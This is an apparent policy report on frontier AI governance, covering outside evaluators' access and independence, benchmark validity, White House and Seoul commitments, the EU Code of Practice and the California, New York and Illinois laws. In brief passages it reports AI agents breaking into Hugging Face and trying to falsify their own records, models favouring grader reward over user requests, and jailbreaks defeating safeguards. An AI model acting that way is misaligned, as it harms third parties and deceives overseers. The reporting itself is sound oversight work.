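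Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators had access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a reposted NPR story. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the investigation isn't independent because OpenAI has the final say over much of it. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

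#### Who pays for them

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that a developer's embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser rule, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could meet Anthropic's rule but not the letter's.

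The non-profits mostly cover their own costs. Transluce will take no money from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and desks. This means the developer doesn't pay their staff, but they depend on donors and can't easily grow as fast as the companies they evaluate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

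Amodei likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and his comparison suggests how a developer could fund its evaluators without choosing them. National banks in the United States pay fees to a federal agency, which hires the examiners and decides what they look at. Banks also can't dismiss their examiners, whereas *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but the new terms don't address this problem.

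### Can benchmark results support a law?

Better access helps little if the tests measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can show how a model will behave once people are using it. They contrast AI tests with crash tests. Engineers know that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because they understand the forces involved. Nobody has a similar theory of why a language model answers as it does, so a good score in one setting doesn't guarantee good performance in another.

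Researchers tested whether the wording of instructions affects safety scores on 11 openly available models. They took 160 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, wrote 20 versions of the instructions around each without changing the request, and collected 35,200 answers. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 per cent between versions, and for one it varied by 20 per cent. Changing a few characters, such as small letters to capitals, could turn a refusal into dangerous advice. The researchers conclude that governments should stop relying on benchmarks and instead regulate how models are used, with compulsory human oversight for risky uses such as medical diagnosis.

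The experiment is sound within its limits, but its conclusion is broader than its evidence. The models were small next to frontier ones, and a variation of five percentage points on 160 requests is only eight answers. More importantly, the benchmark measured models' tendency to refuse, whereas many frontier thresholds concern ability. A model that designs a working attack in a test has shown that it can, and changing the punctuation doesn't alter that. Reassuring results are less reliable, because a model that failed under one set of instructions might have succeeded under another. Rules that regulate only uses would also do little about a model that causes harm before anyone has deployed it, as OpenAI's did.

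Paskov and colleagues had accepted much of the criticism a year earlier. They wrote that the wording of questions and the structure of a test can change results substantially. They also criticised Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 for ignoring how cheaply users could strip out the model's safeguards. But they drew the opposite lesson, that regulators need better tests. They want evaluations to meet four standards:

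- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test itself and not a product of sloppy method, such as too few trials.
- **External validity:** the result says something about behaviour outside the test, which requires testers to try hard to bring out a model's abilities.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give the same result again.
- **Portability:** other organisations can run the test on their own systems.

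They proposed a standing task force of independent researchers, inside the bodies that the EU's AI Act created, to keep these standards up to date. That would help most with the first, third and fourth items on the list. Stanovsky and colleagues think another item, external validity, is impossible without a theory of how models work, and statistics alone can't supply it. Still, doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understood, because trials on patients like their own had gone well and regulators kept watching for side effects. AI evaluations could earn the same limited trust if testers used realistic conditions and developers reported what happened after release. For now, a test result can reasonably trigger extra safeguards or a closer look, but it is too weak to certify that a model is safe.

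### Does needing access make testers lenient?

The best evidence that relying on developers affects testers' reports comes from the testers. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and said that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. METR also discloses social ties to developers' staff, which Gyges considers disqualifying.

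Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called mishandling of sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

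However, the published results include several that no developer would have chosen to publicise. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most of the American institute's tests, according to the joint British and American report on the model. Apollo's research with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what the user had asked for. The Hugging Face report was embarrassing, and one of the investigators went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot".

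Some of these cases are better evidence than others that the testers were not simply lenient. OpenAI had already described the Hugging Face attack at a security conference, so a soft report would have protected the company less than if the attack had still been secret. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the automated research threshold is stronger evidence. METR had no public scandal to respond to and depended on Anthropic for its data, but it still wrote that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic had not said so.

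Access seems to influence testers earlier, when they agree not to examine certain things. METR published damaging findings about OpenAI's agents but accepted terms that kept it from examining the training that produced them and the repairs that followed. Readers know about those terms only because METR described them. Published lists of refused requests would show how common such terms are, and Transluce has promised the first such list for its OpenAI pilot, which should end in January 2027.

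## From voluntary commitments to the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI let Transluce and the other evaluators into its offices because it had promised to. Governments spent much of 2023 and 2024 collecting promises from developers, and the European Union then wrote a code that gave some of those promises legal backing.

Since no regulator can enforce a voluntary commitment, something else has to make the company keep it. Concern for its reputation can do this, but only where outsiders can see whether the company did what it said. A government can also write the commitment into its contracts or refuse to buy from companies that break it. The threat of regulation works on a company that wants to avoid a stricter law or help shape one, as long as legislators seem willing to regulate.

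### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who reported weaknesses. They would also help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish each major model's abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The tests were to cover biological weapons, models that copy themselves and discrimination, so the list included concerns of both the safety and the ethics camps.

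The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, so they did not apply to GPT-4 or Claude 2. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024.

The threat of regulation is plain in the published text of the voluntary commitments, which doesn't list its drafters or mention procurement. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on much the same issues came into force, and the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced an executive order and the pursuit of bipartisan legislation. Slaughter and May, a law firm, pointed out that the companies would have tested their models anyway and that the text didn't specify who would do the testing or how.

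Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen companies could show, by the end of 2024, that they had kept their promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it, and accepted only evidence that the company itself had published. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest with their co-authors.

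The average score was 52 per cent, though Wang and colleagues give 54 in the published version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for first place with 83 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but companies without models that generate them got those points automatically. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average falls to about 46 per cent.

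These figures measure disclosure, although only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company that didn't disclose its security measures scored the same as one that had none. The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 42.5, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Their main criticism is that the White House set up no way to monitor the promises, which left the public with little information on which to judge the companies.

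Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 turned parts of two promises into legal duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training models above the order's compute threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their red-teaming. They didn't have to pass any test. The order asked the Commerce Department for guidance on labelling but didn't require companies to label anything. The companies' reports were confidential, so there are no public compliance figures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

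Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who said that voluntary commitments let policymakers see policy prototypes in action. The order is a good example, though it lasted less than fifteen months.

### From "Emerging processes" to Seoul

In late October 2023, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of good practices in nine areas. Most of the areas matched promises companies had already made to the White House. The main addition was "responsible capability scaling", an approach Anthropic had published five weeks earlier. Officials wrote the document and no company signed it, but the department also asked leading developers to publish their own policies in the same areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* was one of the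 responses.

The department was stricter than the developers about thresholds. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, quotes the department's advice to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research arguably didn't meet that standard in 2026, when METR and the company interpreted it differently.

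At the Bletchley summit a few days later, 29 governments signed a declaration agreeing to study the risks together and build policies suited to their own countries. The declaration put no duties on developers. Four developers also promised pre-release testing at the summit, but this started badly, as Politico's report on the missing access showed.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It isn't obvious whose text this was. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments from sixteen companies, while AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, files the text as a private company's proposal. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" including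 the company's home government, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The Seoul text also repeats nearly the whole White House list as "current best practices". Seven months later, Wang and her colleagues found no public evidence that eleven of the sixteen companies they studied protected their model weights as promised, so most had not publicly shown that they followed one of these "current" practices.

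Twelve of the twenty eventual signatories published a framework, but SaferAI's low scores for stated risk limits suggest that the companies kept their promise about thresholds less well. Anthropic's 2026 policy is also in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't contain, because its firm commitment to delay now depends on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets companies change how they meet the agreed outcomes if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did, but it is hard to read that as permission to make one of the outcomes conditional.

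At the end of the summit, the UK Government reported that countries would also develop proposals on severe risks "alongside AI companies, civil society, and academia" in time for the French summit. The developers who had to set thresholds would therefore also advise governments on what the thresholds should be. Similarly, Pistillo records that 17 Chinese developers later promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development.

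### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The EU's AI Act already required companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risk, but it gave little detail about how. The Code of Practice supplies that detail. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must still comply and has to prove it some other way.

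The European Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Researchers now wrote the drafts themselves, whereas at Seoul they had praised a text that governments and companies had agreed on. The three groups on safety included people who had shaped frontier policy from the start. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical safeguards group. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the 2023 frontier paper, was a vice-chair of the internal governance group, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, was a vice-chair of the risk assessment group. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind the White House scorecard, was a vice-chair of the fourth group, on transparency and copyright.

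Work on the code began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024, which nearly 1,000 people attended, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs produced three drafts, in November, December and March, and took comments after each. The Commission reported that the first draft drew 354 written submissions.

The European Commission gave developers an extra channel by inviting them to separate workshops with the chairs. The rules let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the Commission promised all participants high-level minutes. One of these workshops took place before the first draft came out.

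### The complaint about access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, describes how the process looked to participants outside the developers' workshops. In the large meetings, they submitted questions beforehand and voted for their favourites. They couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat, and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and a participant from Article 19, a free-expression organisation, recalled being told there that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process, while others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them.

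Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. The others did outnumber the developers, but the developers were the ones who met the chairs in small groups.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission's own announcements make this hard to accept. When the third draft came out, the European Commission (2025) again offered developers and member states dedicated workshops, and said that the chairs planned to invite civil society. In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs invited written comments from existing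 participants and observers, and pointed all readers to a website meant to make the text easier to follow.

The arrangement has a better defence than Regnier's. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that it could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. Developers also know things about the rules that others don't, because they have to carry them out. That justifies asking them questions in private, but it doesn't justify withholding the minutes.

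Access matters most if it changed the text. Microsoft and Google both asked governments, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft did so. A duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it. The identical wording shows that the two competitors had coordinated, but not that their lobbying persuaded the chairs, who could have had their own reasons.

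The final text requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to address four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three had been the safety community's main concerns for years, and several chairs came from that community. Rights organisations lost the item they cared about most, discrimination. The companies and some safety researchers may both have wanted that outcome, for quite different reasons, so lobbying alone may not explain it.

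But people from safety organisations were also among the complainants. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Paul Nemitz, who had just retired from the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, made a similar criticism in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They wrote that a few leading American companies had seen the latest version of the text when others had not, and argued that officials had made signatures the measure of success, which let companies threaten not to sign. The US government added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

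Another complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported in June that the two campaign groups were taking it to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and Accenture owned another of the firms, Intellera. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Such summaries can affect a draft if the chairs have hundreds of submissions to get through. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such business ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

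### What the Code asks beyond company policy

The Code's central document is a safety and security framework, which each signatory with a systemic-risk model must write to set out risk levels and the safeguards for each. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, found in the Code's second draft "essentially, the core elements" of the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. The Code's differences from those policies lie outside the framework itself.

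| | Developers' own policies in mid-2025 | The Code's safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers | Each developer chose; OpenAI had just dropped persuasion | The same four for every signatory, plus any others it identifies |
| Who sees the full text | The developer decided | The AI Office receives the framework unredacted and a report on each model |
| Outside testing | Mostly at the developer's discretion | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
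| Serious incidents | No common deadline | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Three ideas in the second draft also went beyond what Pistillo saw in existing policies. Signatories would trace, step by step, how a model could cause each kind of disaster. Where possible, they would define their risk levels on a scale that allows comparison between companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate systems of levels don't allow this. And they would estimate when their models might reach a dangerous level, giving a range or probabilities. The final chapter kept the forecasts. Public officials can hold a company to a forecast in a way they can't with a promise to "monitor" progress.

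The law may have started to influence the companies in turn. Google DeepMind added its level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code made it compulsory to cover that risk. Google had signed the Code by then and needed a way to comply, although it could have been planning the change anyway.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter still leaves developers to write their own frameworks and set their own risk levels.

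### Signatures and powers

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Nemitz and Oueslati note that it announced its refusal in February 2025, five months before the text was final.

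Of the sixteen companies that made the original promise in Seoul, eight signed the full Code and xAI signed part of it. China's Zhipu AI and South Korea's Naver and Samsung are among the companies that did not sign. Mistral signed the Code but never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. Under the Code, it has to write one for the AI Office if it offers a model with systemic risk.

Meta must still comply with the Act without signing the Code, and showing that its own methods work as well as the Code's takes more effort. Nemitz and Oueslati add that American courts might treat ignoring the Code as negligence if a model causes harm, though no court has tested this. The Commission could make the Code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act.

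The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Paskov and colleagues, the Act allows the AI Office to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, ask for safety measures, and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

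The power to evaluate matters most for outside testing. The British and American institutes need a developer's agreement to test a model, but the AI Office can require access to a model on the European market. This power may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Office also needs staff and resolve to use it. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, predicted that the Code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

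The signatories still have a say in how the Code is applied. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply it consistently. The taskforce's interpretations will matter wherever the Code and the Act differ, and they may already differ on energy. The Act requires developers to record the energy they use to develop a model, while the Code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026), the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained, and asked the Commission to explain. If the complaint is right, a company could break the Act even while following the Code meant to help it comply.

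## State laws that require published safety frameworks: California, New York and Illinois

The EU's Code gave developers a way to comply with an existing law. California had no frontier AI law in 2024, and its legislators first tried to pass one that required far more than any developer had promised.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers write safety protocols before training a large model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The protocols had to include a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing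 standards and updated the definitions. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a model the bill covered.

If a model caused death, injury or damage to property, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first offence would have been at least about $10 million.

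Developers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety instead. Anthropic asked for amendments. After legislators made many of them, it wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that California should probably pass it. Among safety researchers, Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored it. Safety researchers backed a bill that three of the largest developers opposed, which suggests that they didn't support only what developers would accept.

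Newsom gave two main reasons for his veto. The bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to everything a large model did, however harmless the setting. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

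A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. His objection about size therefore can't explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. The bills differed mainly in what they required developers to do. Anthropic's view of SB 1047 had also become less favorable by then. Its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee reproduces, contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

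### The report that Newsom commissioned

Newsom asked three people to gather the evidence: Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Carnegie president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic has since recruited. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company. The three led the group of scholars that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June.

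No one who wrote the report listed an AI developer as an affiliation. Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, had also been a vice-chair for the EU's Code, and the reviewers of the draft included Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage. The writers and reviewers also included people from outside the safety community. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her work on biased facial recognition, helped write the report, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions about superintelligence, reviewed the draft.

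Bommasani and colleagues focused on a shortage of information and did not argue for or against any bill. Developers know the most about what their models can do, and the industry had not settled on what to publish. The group wanted to avoid repeating what happened with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer. Because the science of testing AI was immature, they also thought legislators should count simulations, historical comparisons and expert analysis as evidence, alongside harm that had already happened. A law requiring disclosure would produce better evidence for later laws.

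They called their approach "trust but verify", and most of their proposals concerned verification. They wanted legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers, independent checks on safety claims, and a system for reporting harm after release.

One of the report's eight principles advises policymakers to draw on industry expertise and recognise leading safety practices. Its section on whistleblowers observes that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported this might have no protection. The report also notes that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills that would require companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

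### What SB 53 requires

Wiener tried again in 2025. The resulting law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 threshold must publish a short report on each new model, covering basics such as its intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a frontier framework.

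The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Four concern the models: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards based on them, the review before a model is released or widely used inside the company, and the risks of that internal use. The other six concern how the company protects its model weights, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents, governs itself, applies national and international standards, and updates the framework.

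When large developers release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. For models they use internally, they send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public can't see these summaries.

#### Incidents

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can file reports too.

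The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk meets the law's high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

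OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is unclear whether California's law would have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Some of the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack as deception, though it could argue that this did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have left less room for argument. It covered loss of control that damaged property, and it covered deception whether or not it showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

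#### Whistleblowers and fines

Developers may not punish or silence employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee who sues has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

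SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators, so it would be of little help to an employee dismissed for talking to one, as two former OpenAI employees believe they were.

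Only the Attorney General can sue for fines, which reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3 per cent. The section on fines covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

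#### What legislators cut

The bill was stricter in the summer of 2025. In July the committee added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September legislators had removed the audits and several other provisions to meet opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped protections for whistleblowing contractors, including outside testers and auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also notes that they took away the Attorney General's power to change the definitions and had the Department of Technology make recommendations instead.

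A less noticed cut removed most of the required disclosures about outside evaluators. The July text would have required a developer to publish how much access it gave them before release, whether they were independent, and what limits it placed on their work or on what they could reveal. The final law requires developers to disclose only how far evaluators were involved. Beyond that, the public depends on what developers and evaluators choose to disclose, apart from the list of refusals that Transluce has promised.

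Most of these cuts weakened the "verify" half of the experts' advice. The committee pointed out that the audits had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations also used the experts' report against the bill, quoting its warning against thresholds based on a company's size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. Legislators kept the revenue threshold, which they had raised from $100 million to $500 million.

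According to the law firm Mintz (2025), leading developers did not publicly oppose SB 53, and some backed it. Trade associations did most of the public arguing. Labour unions, children's charities and privacy groups supported the bill alongside safety organisations, a broader coalition than the one that defined "frontier model" in 2023.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it, and MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that Hochul might do so to bring RAISE closer to California's law. The final version did move closer, with much lower fines and, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records, no compulsory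 outside evaluation, a proposal that had met fierce opposition.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has requirements similar to California's but also requires the independent audits that the other two states dropped.

| | California's SB 53 | Selected provisions in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Both from the start of 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | New York uses the same revenue threshold |
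| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | New York: within 72 hours |
| Registration | None | New York: large developers register through a state portal by 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Optional | Illinois: every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
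| Main public body | Office of Emergency Services, with the Attorney General suing for fines | New York: a new office for digital innovation and governance, known as DIGIT |

From January, large developers will usually have to report a serious incident to New York first, so its 72-hour limit will probably become the working deadline nationwide. A new centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the safety frameworks and will test advanced models itself, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. The centre began with $55 million in donations and capital, so its independence will depend partly on who the donors are and what they can influence.

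Illinois's audits check whether a developer followed the safety framework it chose, not whether its safety practices are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguishes between these two kinds of audit in its analysis of a federal bill. An auditor who checks only compliance would have to pass a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

A Michigan bill would require outside audits, while a Massachusetts bill would make them optional, as California does. Tam notes that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

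### Which clauses came from developers

SB 53's definition of a framework closely follows Anthropic's 2023 description of its policy. This suggests that company policies were the template for state law, but legislators could have borrowed the phrase without the idea behind it. Four of the law's operative clauses are better evidence.

The first requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". This fits the documents developers had already written, such as Anthropic's Safety Levels and OpenAI's High and Critical. The Seoul commitments also called for thresholds, but defined them by how much risk would be intolerable. The Assembly committee added capability thresholds in July 2025 and presented them as a recommendation from the experts' academic report, which had taken up a practice that began in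 companies.

The second clause has developers apply safeguards based on the results of their assessments. This is the "if-then" structure that Amodei described at Bletchley. The early scaling policies and the Seoul text also called for developers to stop if the safeguards weren't good enough. Legislators left that step out, though they had tried to include something like it in SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

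The third clause covers the security of unreleased model weights. Developers had promised to protect these to the White House in July 2023 and again in Seoul. CSIS found no security measures in the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, Anthropic's mid-2025 proposal for legislators, so this clause must have another source. The clause also covers theft by "internal or external parties". Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard in May 2025. SB 53 requires it to describe how it deals with insiders but doesn't set a standard.

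A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic was already keeping a public log of changes, and the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain changes of approach.

Much of the rest came from elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues based incident reporting on adverse-event systems in other regulated fields, which require companies to report and allow the public to do so. The whistleblower rules come from employment law, and SB 1047 had included a version of them. Anthropic's policy already gave staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it couldn't give them a right to sue. Only a legislature could create the fines and the ban on misleading statements. Wiener also kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, which no scaling policy had proposed.

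The template claim is therefore right about the law's central requirement, the safety framework, which developers and safety researchers devised. It is wrong about much of the rest of the law, because academics and legislators contributed most of the ways to check whether a company is telling the truth. Legislators then removed some of these checks.

CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Developers' influence may explain this, or the modest bills may have been easier to pass because companies can't easily call a requirement impossible when they already meet it. The two explanations are hard to separate because developers decide what current practice is. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but in June 2026 it listed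 SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the building blocks of a future federal framework.

### Binding a company to its own document

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. If it then releases a model without the test, California's Attorney General can sue. But if the developer first changes its framework to require the test only for major releases, it can legally skip the test for a minor one. It must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days of making it. The state cannot reject either version of the framework as too weak.

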